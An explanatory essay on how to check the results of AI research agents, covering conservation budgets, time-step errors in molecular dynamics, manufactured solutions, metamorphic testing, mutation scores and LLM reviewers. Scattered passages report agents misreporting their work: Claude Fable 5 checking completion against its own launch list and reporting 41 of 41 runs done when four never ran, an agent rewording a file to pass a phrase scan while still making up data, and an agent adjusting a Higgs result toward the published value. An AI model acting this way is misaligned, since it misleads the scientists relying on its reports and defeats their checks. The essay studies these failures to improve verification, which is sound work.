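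Yuan and Ramanathan's system shows how such rules can affect valid results. It gives lower priority to curves that are nearly flat or cover a narrow range, though they acknowledge that real limits can look like this. Its checks against values in the text rejected 26 curves, and its unit and convention checks sent 20 papers for human review, but nobody measured how many of the rejected curves were right. The system can also look for a standard unit factor that would bring an implausible value back into range. Such a correction could make a real thousandfold surprise look ordinary and leave no sign of it. The system switches off automatic correction when the quantity shown in a graph is uncertain, partly to avoid changing valid squared values.

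It is safer to reject a result automatically only when it breaks a hard limit, and to send a possible but implausible result to a person with the original value unchanged. The tester should also hide the plausible range from the agent, which may otherwise keep revising its analysis until the result falls inside. Moreno and colleagues' agent did something similar when it revised its Higgs measurement after getting a value below the published one.

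## What do conservation laws and exact solutions reveal about a simulation?

Units and rough estimates test one number at a time, but the numbers in a simulation also have to agree with each other. Mass, energy and electric charge can't appear from nowhere, so for any region and any period,

what enters − what leaves = the change in what is stored.

The residual is the left side minus the right side. Here is an invented water budget for a reservoir over one month, in millions of cubic metres:

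| Term | Amount | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| River inflow | 120 | 4 |
| Rain | 20 | 1 |
| River outflow | 98 | 3 |
| Evaporation | 24 | 3 |
| Increase in storage | 14 | 2 |

The net inflow is 18 and the storage grew by 14, so the residual is 4. If the errors are independent, the residual's uncertainty is √(4² + 1² + 3² + 3² + 2²), or 6.2, so the budget closes within its uncertainty. An agent that forgot evaporation would get a residual of 28 ± 5.5, which is clearly wrong. But an agent that forgot both evaporation and rain would get 8 ± 5.4 and would probably pass, because the two mistakes nearly cancel.

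A simulation has no measurement error, so a tester can set a much tighter tolerance than for measured data. Any residual beyond rounding and the method's known approximations means the program creates or destroys a quantity it should conserve, or someone has left out a term.

### Leaks in climate models

Irving, Hobbs and colleagues (2021), in *A Mass and Energy Conservation Analysis of Drift in the CMIP6 Ensemble*, calculated mass and energy budgets for an international collection of climate models. They used control runs, in which greenhouse gases and other outside influences stay constant. In a typical model, ACCESS-CM2, a net 0.37 watts per square metre entered at the top of the atmosphere. The ocean, which stores nearly all the surplus heat, gained only 0.18, so 0.19 was unaccounted for. The missing energy is tiny compared with incoming sunlight, but the real planet is currently gaining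 only 0.4 to 1.0 watts per square metre.

In the MIROC models, leaks of roughly −41.5 watts per square metre in the ocean and +38.0 elsewhere largely cancelled, leaving a total leak of about −3.5.

A residual can also come from the archived data rather than the model. According to ACCESS-CM2's archive, only 0.02 watts per square metre entered the ocean surface, although the ocean gained 0.18. People familiar with the model found that the archived variable left out several heat flows involving ice and snow. Including them closed the ocean's heat budget.

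Climate researchers usually handle leaks by fitting a smooth curve to the control run and subtracting it from their other runs. This works for energy because the leak is nearly constant. After the subtraction, Irving and colleagues compared how the two sides of each budget varied. The slope between them should be about 1. For ACCESS-CM2, it was 0.98 or 0.99 for energy but only 0.39 for atmospheric water, a budget that no model closed.

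Subtracting the energy leak from the results does not repair the model. One cause of the leak is that most atmosphere models do not track the heat that moisture carries. Water usually evaporates from the ocean at a higher temperature than it returns as rain, so the ocean loses 0.15 to 0.30 watts per square metre.

Some models correct the total of a conserved quantity while they run. The US Department of Energy's model, E3SM, has an "energy fixer" because its atmosphere and ocean define energy differently. E3SM's *Conservation of mass, energy, and water* says the goal should be to remove the fixer eventually. With a fixer in place, the total balances even when the model has an underlying fault, so a tester should also check the size of the correction. *Conservation of Dry Air, Water, and Energy in CAM*, by Harrop, Pritchard and colleagues, reports that an adjustment to conserve dry air in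 the atmosphere model CAM6 exposed a separate problem, an inconsistency in how the model's energy budget treats water.

### A time step that is too long

A molecular-dynamics program calculates the forces on a set of atoms, moves them forward by a short time step and repeats this millions of times. The step is often 1 or 2 femtoseconds (fs, millionths of a billionth of a second). If nothing outside acts on the atoms, their total energy should stay constant.

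The fastest vibration limits the step. Treat a chemical bond as a spring with period *T* and angular frequency *ω* = 2π/*T*, so that a stretch of *x* causes an acceleration of −*ω*²*x*. The standard Verlet method finds each new position from the previous two. With a step of *h*,

*x*<sub>n+1</sub> = 2*x*<sub>n</sub> − *x*<sub>n−1</sub> − *h*²*ω*²*x*<sub>n</sub>.

Suppose each step multiplies *x* by a constant *λ*. Then

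*λ*² − (2 − *h*²*ω*²)*λ* + 1 = 0.

The two solutions multiply to 1. If *hω* is below 2, they are complex numbers of size 1, and the bond vibrates steadily. If *hω* is above 2, one of them has a size greater than 1, and the vibration grows with every step. The step must therefore be shorter than 2/*ω*, or *T*/π. *Adaptive multi-stage integrators for optimal energy conservation in molecular simulations* (2015) notes that some researchers consider a stricter limit, *T*/(√2π), more realistic.

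For a fast bond with a period of 10 fs, the two limits are 3.2 fs and 2.3 fs. The same equations give the errors at each step length:

| Time step | Vibration frequency | Bond's total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fs | 2% too high | Highest value 1.1 times the lowest |
| 2 fs | 8% too high | 1.7 times |
| 3 fs | 31% too high | 9 times |
| 3.5 fs | No steady vibration | Blows up: the stretch grows 2.4-fold per step |
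| 10 fs | No steady vibration | Blows up: the stretch grows 37-fold per step |

In a real molecule, where bonds are not perfect springs, the energy can also drift steadily at steps below the limit.

Merz and Shirts (2018) turn this into a more sensitive test in *Testing for physical validity in molecular simulations*. Halving the time step should reduce the fluctuations in total energy to a quarter. In one example, they simulated argon atoms with a force that dropped abruptly to zero beyond a certain distance. The fluctuations did not shrink with shorter steps, which revealed the fault. When the force fell smoothly to zero, the fluctuations shrank as expected. The developers of GROMACS, a widely used simulation program, have run such tests before every major release since 2018.

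### What a thermostat can hide

Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, use the time step to illustrate three levels of error severity. If a user asks for 2 fs and the agent sets 1 fs, the error is benign because the run is only slower. If the agent sets 10 fs, the error is loud because the simulation crashes. If it sets 3 fs, the error is silent. They say that silent errors "leave no signal in outputs" and that only inspecting the script can catch them.

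This is too strong for the 3 fs step. The table above shows that a constant-energy run with flexible bonds would have obvious energy swings. But most simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that adds or removes heat to hold the average temperature at a chosen value, so the temperature can look right even when the step is too long.

Asthagiri and Beck (2023), in *Equilibration between Translational and Rotational Modes in Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, simulated water with rigid bonds, which many researchers use to allow longer time steps. With a 3 fs step and a thermostat set to 298.15 K, the average temperature was about 298 K. But the temperature calculated from the molecules' translation was 300.6 K and the temperature calculated from their rotation was 295.3 K, when the two should be equal. The gap was still about 2 K at 2 fs and vanished only at 0.5 fs. The calculated entropy of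 forming a small cavity in the water differed by nearly 50% between steps of 0.5 and 2 fs. An agent that chose 1 fs instead of the requested 2 fs might therefore get a better answer.

Errors can be more extreme with machine-learned models that predict forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy. In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) found that one such model heated simulated water by about 7,000 billion degrees per second without a thermostat. Another model, ORB, gave an average temperature only 1 K too high with a strong thermostat, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 K too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 K too cold.

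A tester can expose these faults by calculating separate temperatures for different atoms and kinds of motion. The tester can also track the total energy, after accounting for heat the thermostat has added or removed. That total should stay constant, and Bigi and colleagues note that its drift shows how much energy faulty forces are adding.

Park and colleagues' agents made other silent errors in practice, and an energy check would have missed all of these:

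| Silent error | What could expose it besides the script |
|---|---|
| When measuring how far lithium ions travel, the agent subtracts the ions' own average motion instead of the whole liquid's | A made-up trajectory of two particles wandering independently, for which the mistake halves the answer |
| A missing option in the heat-flow calculation | A material of known thermal conductivity |
| The main run starts from the wrong snapshot | A comparison of its density with the average |
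| The agent reports a diffusion rate from a poor fit without saying so | The fit's R², which should be at least 0.97 |

In the first two cases, the atoms move correctly and the mistake is in the analysis. In the third, the simulation conserves energy as well at the wrong density as it would at the right one.

Reading the script did help. On the heat-flow task, 42% of the agent's scripts passed at first. Adding a second model to annotate the software manual raised this to 72%, and adding reviewers to check each script raised it to 95%, because the reviewers detected the missing option. Park and colleagues then ran their full system, Paimon, 30 times on a battery-electrolyte problem. Four runs ended in silent errors, compared with 12 of 30 for a single agent with the same instructions and tools. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5, which is now more than a year old.

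### Balanced books, wrong physics

Many programs conserve a quantity by design. For example, a program can simulate heat in a metal rod by dividing the rod into cells and adding to each cell exactly the heat it takes from its neighbour. If the ends are insulated, the total heat stays constant whatever formula the program uses for the flow, even if an agent makes the conductivity ten times too large or makes heat flow from cold to hot.

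### Manufacturing an exact solution

A tester can check whether a program solves its equation correctly by comparing the program's output with an exact solution. Few realistic problems have one, but the tester can choose a solution first and then find the problem it solves. Salari and Knupp described this approach, the method of manufactured solutions, in a 2000 report.

Suppose a program should solve

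−*u*″ + *u* = *f*

between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, with *u* = 0 at both ends. The tester chooses *u* = sin(π*x*). Substituting it into the left side gives the source term, *f* = (π² + 1) sin(π*x*). The tester gives the program this *f* and compares its output with sin(π*x*). The chosen solution does not have to be physically realistic.

The program divides the line into cells of width *h* and approximates *u*″ with a standard formula whose error is proportional to *h*². Doubling the number of cells should therefore cut the error to a quarter. These are the largest errors for a correct program and for two faulty ones:

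| Cells | Correct | Wrong sign on *u* | Right-hand end placed one cell too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0075 | 0.237 | 0.274 |
| 20 | 0.0019 | 0.228 | 0.147 |
| 40 | 0.0005 | 0.226 | 0.076 |

If two grids have errors *E*₁ and *E*₂ and cell widths *h*₁ and *h*₂, the observed order is log(*E*₁/*E*₂)/log(*h*₁/*h*₂). The correct program has order 2. The misplaced end reduces this to about 1, so the program would still approach the right answer as the grid is refined, but far too slowly.

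With the wrong sign, the error levels off at about 0.23 because the program is solving a different equation. A tester without the exact solution could easily miss this. The program's answers change by 0.0085 from the first grid to the second and by 0.0021 from the second to the third, a fourfold drop that looks like second-order convergence.

As with simulated data, the tester should derive the source term independently of the program, so that the same mistake does not appear in both. A manufactured solution tests only the parts of the program needed to compute it. The one above is zero at both ends, so it would not reveal a program that ignores nonzero boundary values. It also can't show whether −*u*″ + *u* = *f* was the right equation for the real problem.

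### Solvers written by AI

Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, shows how little convergence proves on its own. The task was to calculate the electrical impedance between an electrode on heart muscle and a distant ground, which is 93.95 ohms. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a correct program in 88 lines, and Dovelos then made five versions with one faulty line each. All five converged as the grid became finer. The last column gives the conditions under which a manufactured solution should expose each bug:

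| Bug | Impedance (ohms) | Would a manufactured solution expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | If the test uses the program's own boundary code |
| Tissue and blood conductivities swapped | 136.7 | If the test includes both materials |
| Voltage applied to only one face of the electrode | 390.9 | If the test includes the electrode |
| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 | If the tester compares currents as well as voltages |
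| Geometric factor missing from the equation | 0.393 | Yes |

A smaller model, Qwen 3.8, wrote an 814-line program that never solved the equation. It set the voltage to zero everywhere except on the boundaries. Its answers converged, but its impedance was too small by a factor of 1.5 million. Dovelos notes that a manufactured solution or a rough estimate would have caught the error.

Dovelos's own check compares a voltage field that matches the required boundary voltages with a current that conserves charge exactly. The two agree only for the true solution, so the gap between them puts a guaranteed limit on the error. This check caught all five bugs and did not support the Qwen program's answer. Checking conservation alone would not have been enough, because a helper program can construct a charge-conserving current even for a voltage field that is zero away from the boundaries.

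Other researchers now use manufactured solutions to test agents directly. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) has agents write solvers without seeing the exact solution. In one example, the agent's relative error was 6.5 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, well below the limit of 10<sup>−6</sup>. *MOOSEnger* (2026) uses ten manufactured problems to test an agent that writes input files for MOOSE, an established simulation program. The agent chooses the material properties and boundary conditions, so the test covers those choices too.

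Agents can also use the method while they work. *GAV* (2026) describes a system that learns from existing data what realistic solutions look like, generates new ones and derives a matching problem for each. The agent then uses these problems to test and improve its program. This keeps the agent from deriving the source term from its own mistaken equation.

The expected convergence rate depends on the method the agent chose. In *CodePDE* (2025), GPT-4o mini failed only 8.6% of convergence tests because it kept to simple first-order methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, also old models now, used higher-order methods much more often. A tester who checked only that errors shrink would not notice a second-order program converging at first order, as in the example with the misplaced end.

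## What can be checked when nobody knows the right answer?

A test oracle is anything a tester can use to decide whether an output is correct. Certified samples, simulated truths and exact solutions are all oracles, but new research usually has none because it is looking for an answer nobody knows yet. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if the right output could be worked out in theory but not in practice.

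Kanewala and Bieman (2014), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies and found that this problem is common in science. Some scientists thought they had to change their physics model before discovering that small faults in the code were to blame. Most of the nine workarounds in the review get an oracle from somewhere else, such as an experiment or an expert's judgement. Another program, written independently, can also be used for comparison. It is hard to tell which program is wrong when the two disagree, and both may be wrong even when they agree, because independently written programs sometimes fail in the same way. Two runs of one AI model are even less independent, as the repeated error in Wu and colleagues' eye study showed.

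### Predicting how the answer should change

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a method for testing a program without knowing the correct output. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, runs the program again and compares the two outputs. The predicted effect is called a metamorphic relation.

Suppose a program finds the shortest route from A to B in a large road network with no one-way streets. Proving that no shorter route exists would be difficult, but the program must report the same distance from B to A. If the route passes through C, the shortest distances from A to C and from C to B must also add up to the total. These checks compare the results of several runs. Conservation laws can also be checked without knowing the right answer, but they test a single run.

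The same idea works for an analysis of gene activity. Suppose an agent compares three treated samples with three untreated ones. For one gene, the base-2 logarithms of the counts are 7, 8 and 9 in the treated samples and 5, 6 and 7 in the untreated ones. An ordinary two-sided *t*-test gives these results:

| Input | Log2 ratio | *t* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2.45 | 0.070 |
| Genes in a different order | 2 | 2.45 | 0.070 |
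| Groups swapped | −2 | −2.45 | 0.070 |
| Every sample duplicated | 2 | 3.87 | 0.003 |

Each change can expose a different mistake. If the agent sorts its results by p-value and then pastes in the gene names in their original order, reordering the genes will change which gene gets which result. If it uses a one-sided test by mistake, swapping the groups will change the p-value from 0.035 to 0.965.

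Duplicating the samples adds no real evidence, but the p-value should shrink because the test treats the copies as independent samples. It is better to predict the size of the change as well. With *N* samples in total, *t* should grow by a factor of √[(2*N* − 2)/(*N* − 2)], or 1.58 here. If the agent's code always assumes three samples per group, the p-value still falls, but only to 0.052, so a tester who checked only for a decrease would miss the error.

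An analysis can satisfy all three relations and still be wrong. If the agent uses natural logarithms instead of base-2, every ratio is too small by the same factor, so this gene's ratio comes out as 1.39. It stays at 1.39 when the genes are reordered or the samples duplicated, and becomes −1.39 when the groups are swapped. The p-values are correct throughout. An agent that had the group labels backwards from the start would also pass.

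A fourth relation can catch both errors. *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software* suggests duplicating all the reads from one gene. If the tester duplicates them only in the treated samples, the gene's log2 ratio should rise by about 1. If the analysis uses natural logarithms instead, the value rises by only 0.69, and if the labels are reversed, it falls.

But suppose the agent had mistakenly doubled every count in the treated samples. This gene's ratio would be 3 instead of 2, and it would still change correctly in all four tests. The ERCC spike-ins with a known ratio of 1:1 would reveal this error.

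### Relations tested on real programs

*An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2009) applied the method to two programs. One of them, GNLab, simulates networks of genes that raise or lower each other's activity. Each link between two genes has a weight from −1 to 1, so adding a link with a weight of zero should change nothing, but it changed the output on all three test networks.

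The fault was in a formula that the developer had chosen,

*K* = 2000 − 1950|*w*|,

where *w* is the link's weight and *K* is the activity level at which the controlling gene has half its full effect. A weight of zero gives a *K* of 2,000, which still allows a weak effect. Under the program's default settings, a gene that nothing controls settles at a level of 1,000. A zero-weight link from such a gene would change the other gene's production rate by about 6%. The code followed the formula correctly, so a test based only on the program's specification might have missed the fault.

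The second program, SeqMap, which matches reads to a genome, satisfied all nine relations. Chen, Ho and colleagues then made small random changes to the code of both programs. Nine altered versions of GNLab and three of SeqMap behaved differently from the originals in the functions under test, and all 12 violated at least one relation. All nine GNLab versions violated the zero-weight relation, but the original program did too, so that violation alone does not show that the test detected the changes. Most of the nine also violated other relations, but none violated the relations about adding or deleting genes.

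Giannoulatou, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Verification and validation of bioinformatics software without a gold standard*, tested three widely used programs that match reads to a genome. They changed the input in nine ways that they thought should not affect where a read ends up. These are the results for real data with paired reads, where a "fail" may mean that only a few reads moved:

| Change to the input | BWA | Bowtie | Bowtie2 |
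|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the order of the reads | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Replace each read with its opposite strand | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Duplicate every read | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Remove half the reads | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Lengthen each read by 20 letters | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Rerun only the reads that found no match | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Rerun only the reads that found a match | Fail | Pass | Pass |
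| Raise the quality scores | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Correct mismatched letters | Fail | Pass | Fail |

BWA failed the shuffling test because where it places some reads depends on their position in the file. When a read fits several places equally well, BWA picks one at random, but it starts from the same random seed in every run. Running it twice on the same file therefore gives identical results, so a repeatability test would not reveal the problem. Bowtie and Bowtie2 calculate a new seed from each read's name, letters and quality scores, so they pass the shuffling test but can move a read when its quality scores change.

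Shuffling the reads also changed a later result, the number of variants that a standard pipeline found in one person's genome. The number still differed after Giannoulatou and colleagues removed the reads that BWA had marked as ambiguous or given a mapping quality of zero. The results agreed only when they used a stricter quality threshold.

Some of the failures came from mistakes in the relations themselves. The testers concluded that a correct program need not satisfy two of their nine relations, the ones on opposite strands and longer reads. For example, the programs expect paired reads to point in particular directions, and the testers had reversed those directions. A relation is a claim about how a correct program behaves, so a wrong relation causes false alarms just as a wrong answer key does. If an agent proposes the relations for its own analysis, someone who knows the field should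 review them before anyone relies on the results.

### An astronomy search with nothing to compare against

Zhou's X-ray astronomy pipeline uses similar relations to test the analysis tools that its agents write. For each new tool, a lead agent requests tests of whether the results stay the same when the tool is rerun or its input is split or combined. It also requests tests of whether the results agree with trusted routines and fall within stated bounds.

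How the tester splits the data can affect which faults the check reveals. The pipeline's trusted, human-written code once contained two faults that a person later reported. It dropped one of the telescope's three detectors, and it added uncertainties instead of their squares. Splitting an observation into shorter periods would probably have revealed neither, because the same faults would affect every piece. Analysing each detector separately and combining the results by hand should have revealed both.

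The pipeline's hardest case was a search for a time lag between two quantities, *q* and *u*, that together describe the strength and direction of X-ray polarization. A lag would suggest that the polarization direction was rotating. Zhou knew of no published measurement of such a lag, so a false detection was the main risk. The agents were told in advance that finding no lag would be a correct and publishable result.

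Only 11 of the 45 observations that the pipeline could read had enough data. They gave 12 segments. One segment, from the source Cygnus X-3, showed a possible lag of about 16 hours with a p-value of 0.006. The chance that at least one of 12 independent tests would give a p-value that low is 1 − (1 − 0.006)<sup>12</sup>, or about 7%. The pipeline therefore labeled the lag a candidate and not a detection.

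Even 7% may be too low, because the agents estimated chance results by shuffling the order of the *u* values. Shuffling destroys any slow drift in the values, and slow drifts can produce apparent lags by chance. To learn which lags the other 11 segments rule out, a tester would have to inject lags of known size and see which ones the search finds.

The agents' checks on each other were also weaker than planned. The pipeline has two analyst agents so that they can compare their work, but one calculated every result and the other only redrew the plots. A reviewing agent compared the code with the method's published formula, but it also said that the paper the formula came from explained an odd feature of the results. The paper does not discuss that feature.

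### Open problems set by scientists

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to grade research that has no reference answer. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and listed the conditions a good study would have to meet. Some conditions concern honesty, such as whether every number in the paper traces back to a log. Others concern the required files and the scientific goals. The AI agents could see all the conditions from the start.

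Nine agents attempted each problem, with no time limit, and none of the 135 submissions met every condition. Twenty-one passed all the honesty conditions: 11 from GPT-6 Astra, six from GPT-5.6 Sol and four from Claude Opus 5.5. One submission was complete, and none met all the scientific conditions. A submission failed a whole category if it failed a single item in it. GPT-6 Astra still satisfied 98% of the individual honesty items and 84% of the rest.

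Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 submissions and found that the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work in 58 of them. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the runs had finished, using the launch script's list of runs instead of the original plan. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent relied on this result in its later reviews.

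The honesty verdicts in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) depend partly on the judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the models under test. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the submissions, it ranked the groups of agents (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and the open-weight models) in the same order but passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had.

They also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of the 53 results that lacked proper support, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. For instance, one paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but that score belonged to the older method that the new one was supposed to improve on. The other six were missing from the files, and some of those came from earlier publications.

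Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the agent's output is not enough. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered reported values to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched some number in the files. They wrote a stricter program that also compares the words around each number in the paper with the labels in the files, and accepts a number only if it fits better than ten altered versions. Of the 85 results it accepted, people judged 78 correctly sourced. But it accepted only about a quarter of all results, and most of those it did not accept were also correctly sourced, so a failure calls for a closer look but does not prove an error.

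Even a perfect version of this program would show only that the paper agrees with the agent's records. In the case of the 41 completed runs, every number in the paper could have come from the right run even with the four experiments missing.

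## What share of errors do the checks catch?

A tester can estimate a check's detection rate by planting errors and counting how many the check flags. Software engineers have a systematic version of this called mutation analysis, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described in 1978. The tester makes one small change to a working program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and reruns the checks on the altered program, called a mutant. The tester counts the mutant as caught if any check fails, then restores the original program and plants the next error.

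Some changes have no effect on the output, whatever the input. No comparison of outputs could catch these equivalent mutants, so the tester leaves them out. The mutation score is

mutants caught / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

Here are six mutants of a program that calculates a standard deviation. The test data are 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9, and the right answer is 2.138.

| Planted error | Output | Difference |
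|---|---|---|
| Adds the mean to each value instead of subtracting it | 10.90 | 410% |
| Leaves out the final square root | 4.571 | 114% |
| Skips the first value when adding up the squares | 1.813 | 15% |
| Divides by 8 instead of 7 | 2.000 | 6.5% |
| Skips the first value when calculating the mean | 2.155 | 0.8% |
| Subtracts each value from the mean instead of the reverse | 2.138 | None |

The last mutant is equivalent because squaring removes the sign. A test with a 0.1% tolerance catches the other five, for a score of 100%. The score falls to 80% at a tolerance of 5%, 60% at 10% and 40% at 20%.

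Checks on numerical code need some tolerance because rounding can make a correct program's last digits differ slightly between machines. But testers often allow far more than rounding requires. In a 2009 study of mutants of scientific code, Hook and Kelly found that tightening the tolerance was often more effective than running more tests. The size of the test dataset also matters. With 1,000 values instead of eight, dividing by the wrong number changes the standard deviation by only 0.05%, so even the 0.1% tolerance would miss the error.

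Salari and Knupp used planted errors to test the method of manufactured solutions, which compares a program's output with an exact solution that the tester chose in advance. Their 2000 report describes 21 blind cases, one of which contained no error. The method caught the errors that made the program converge on the right answer too slowly or not at all. The errors it missed, such as a redundant loop that wasted computing time, did not affect the solution's accuracy.

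### Code that the checks never run

A check cannot catch an error that its inputs never trigger. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, measured how often this happens when language models translate programs from C into Rust. The original program supplies the known answer, since a correct translation gives the same output on any valid input. Hassnain ran translations from eleven published systems on new inputs and found 160 defects, 121 of which appeared only on inputs that the systems' own checks had never run.

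One translation was supposed to calculate *n*(2*n* − 1) but calculated *n*² instead. It had passed two checks, one of which never reached the line that compares the translation with the original program. Even if it had reached that line, the check might still have missed the error, because it tried the original only at *n* = 0 and *n* = 1, where the two formulas agree. In another system, a test printed a failure message but returned a success code to the operating system, and the check read only the code.

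Hassnain also planted bugs to measure how many the new tests would catch. The tests caught 91% of the bugs in one system's code but only 20% in another's, so the count of 160 defects is probably too low. In the second system, the tests missed 935 mutants (planted code changes) that Hassnain could not show to be equivalent to the original code, and 619 of these were in code that the test inputs never ran. A tester can use such a result to decide where to add inputs. Of the 34 translation systems Hassnain surveyed, only one had tested its check on translations known to be wrong.

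### Sixty-five defects in an astronomy toolkit

The most detailed count for AI-written scientific code comes from Zhou's X-ray astronomy pipeline. When the pipeline needs a new analysis tool, one agent writes the tool and its tests. The code then goes through seven automatic checks, which include running the tests twice and scanning the text for 35 phrases that often accompany invented results. If the code passes, a language model from a different company reviews it.

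Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the toolkit, one at a time, and also submitted 69 changes with no planted defect:

| Planted defect | Number | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by reviewer | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values, with a suspicious phrase | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Invented values, without one | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong result, with a test that exposes it | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
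| Wrong result, with a test that misses it | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limit, such as an unjustified fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing test file or tool description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Designed to exploit weaknesses in the automatic checks | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |

Zhou planted four of the wrong results twice, once in a tool with a test that exposed the error and once in a tool with a test that missed it. The four were a reversed polarization angle, a confusion of degrees with radians, the wrong calibration period and a half-bin shift. The automatic checks caught all four with the first kind of test and none with the second, although the code was equally wrong both times. The overall rate of 18 in 65, or 28%, therefore depends heavily on how many good tests Zhou chose to include, and it isn't a reliable estimate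 of what the same checks would catch on another project.

The reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 46 of the 47 defects that reached it, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 clean changes (58%). Rejecting submissions at random at that rate would have stopped only about 27 of the 47 defects. GPT-5.6 Sol also named the planted defect in 44 of the 46 cases it stopped. Most of its complaints about the clean changes pointed to real weaknesses, usually incomplete tests, so whether these rejections count as false alarms depends on the standard the tester sets.

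The reviewer's approval is much more informative than its rejection. The reviewer was about 20 times as likely to approve a clean change as a defective one, but only 1.7 times as likely to reject a defective change as a clean one.

Zhou then compared eight models from five companies as reviewers. They caught from 31 to 46 of the 47 defects, or about 82% on average, and rejected from 0 to 40 of the clean changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most clean changes. They sometimes gave different verdicts on identical copies of a clean submission.

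False alarms can leave quantities unmeasured because the pipeline allows only five submissions per tool. In one rerun of the Cygnus X-1 analysis, the reviewer rejected all five versions of a tool, and the pipeline could measure only 8 of the 14 quantities. A laboratory might accept such gaps if a wrong number would be worse than a missing one.

When Zhou switched off the phrase scan or the tests, the reviewer caught everything they would have stopped. The automatic checks therefore added no detection in this experiment, although they are much cheaper than a reviewer and rejected none of the clean changes. They did raise false alarms in ordinary use. The phrase scan once rejected a test file that contained the word "synthetic". The agent reworded and resubmitted the file, and the reviewer approved it, although the test still generated made-up data, which the pipeline's rules forbid.

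### Faulty checks

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery*, tested whether an agent would notice when a check itself went wrong. Their agent, DREAMS, looks for porous crystals that could capture carbon dioxide, and uses programs called validators to reject crystal structures that contain mistakes. The team corrupted the validators' results in nine of 24 batches of 200 structures. In three of those nine, the team gave passing scores to 20 bad structures. In the other six, it marked 6 or 12 good structures as having a carbon atom with too few bonds.

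Each method's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of corrupted batches it handled correctly and the share of sound batches it left alone. DREAMS, which reviews the results after each validator, scored 0.92. The same language model with the same tools scored 0.82 when it decided what to check, mostly because it overlooked bad structures among the accepted ones. Without tools, the model missed almost all the faults. Fixed rules raised too many false alarms.

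This was a fairly easy test. Every corrupted batch had at least one count outside its normal range, and the agents knew the ranges. Also, rerunning a validator always gave the right result. That is realistic for a file that was corrupted once, but a validator with a bug in its code would give the same wrong result again.

Checks that always pass are particularly hard to question. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) describes software for evaluating AI agents that review banks' credit models. Three successive versions passed all of their own checks (15, 41 and 62, respectively) but contained nine defects between them. In one, the program that was supposed to compare a model with a reference never ran the model, so every comparison passed. In another, the software silently repaired a case file that someone had tampered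 with.

Design reviews, not the checks, found these defects. Ahmadi Achachlouei then recreated them as 16 mutants, and the current version catches all 16. Three of the mutants survived until Ahmadi Achachlouei added checks aimed at them, so the perfect score shows that the old defects have not returned but is little guide to how many new ones the checks would catch.

Published benchmarks have similar problems. *Veritas: A Verifier Generation Harness for Agent Tasks* (unrelated to the medical-imaging system VERITAS) audited the official checkers for 82 tasks in one benchmark and found that 27 checkers accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. One checker graded lists of genes whose activity differs between samples, but it ignored any gene wrongly included, so an agent could have reported every gene without losing points for false positives.

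### Language models as reviewers

Language models have become much better at finding errors in written research. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED, a benchmark built from economics papers about the effects of government policies. It measures recall, the share of known errors that a model finds. By February 2026, the best models found five in six errors, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about 18 months earlier. In July, Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%.

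The 99% applies to papers with a single known error. Recall falls when a paper contains more than one, which may be the usual case. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes The Economist's report that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's automated reviewer found errors in all 1,000 AI-written papers it reviewed, and severe errors in 842. Models' stated confidence is also too unreliable to show which papers a person needs to check.

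The count of 842 depends on precision, the share of flagged errors that are real. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge precision for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so their precision result and the 99% recall are for different reviewers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports precision for another system, which looks for mistakes in published AI research. Experts examined 316 of its flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. At that rate, about one flag in six is false, so a paper with only one flag may have no errors.

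Precision can look much worse than it is if nobody checks whether the flagged errors are real, because real errors missing from the benchmark's list lower the score. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors in each test document and counted anything else the models reported as a false alarm, even if it was a real mistake already in the document. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) likewise gave credit only for errors on its list.

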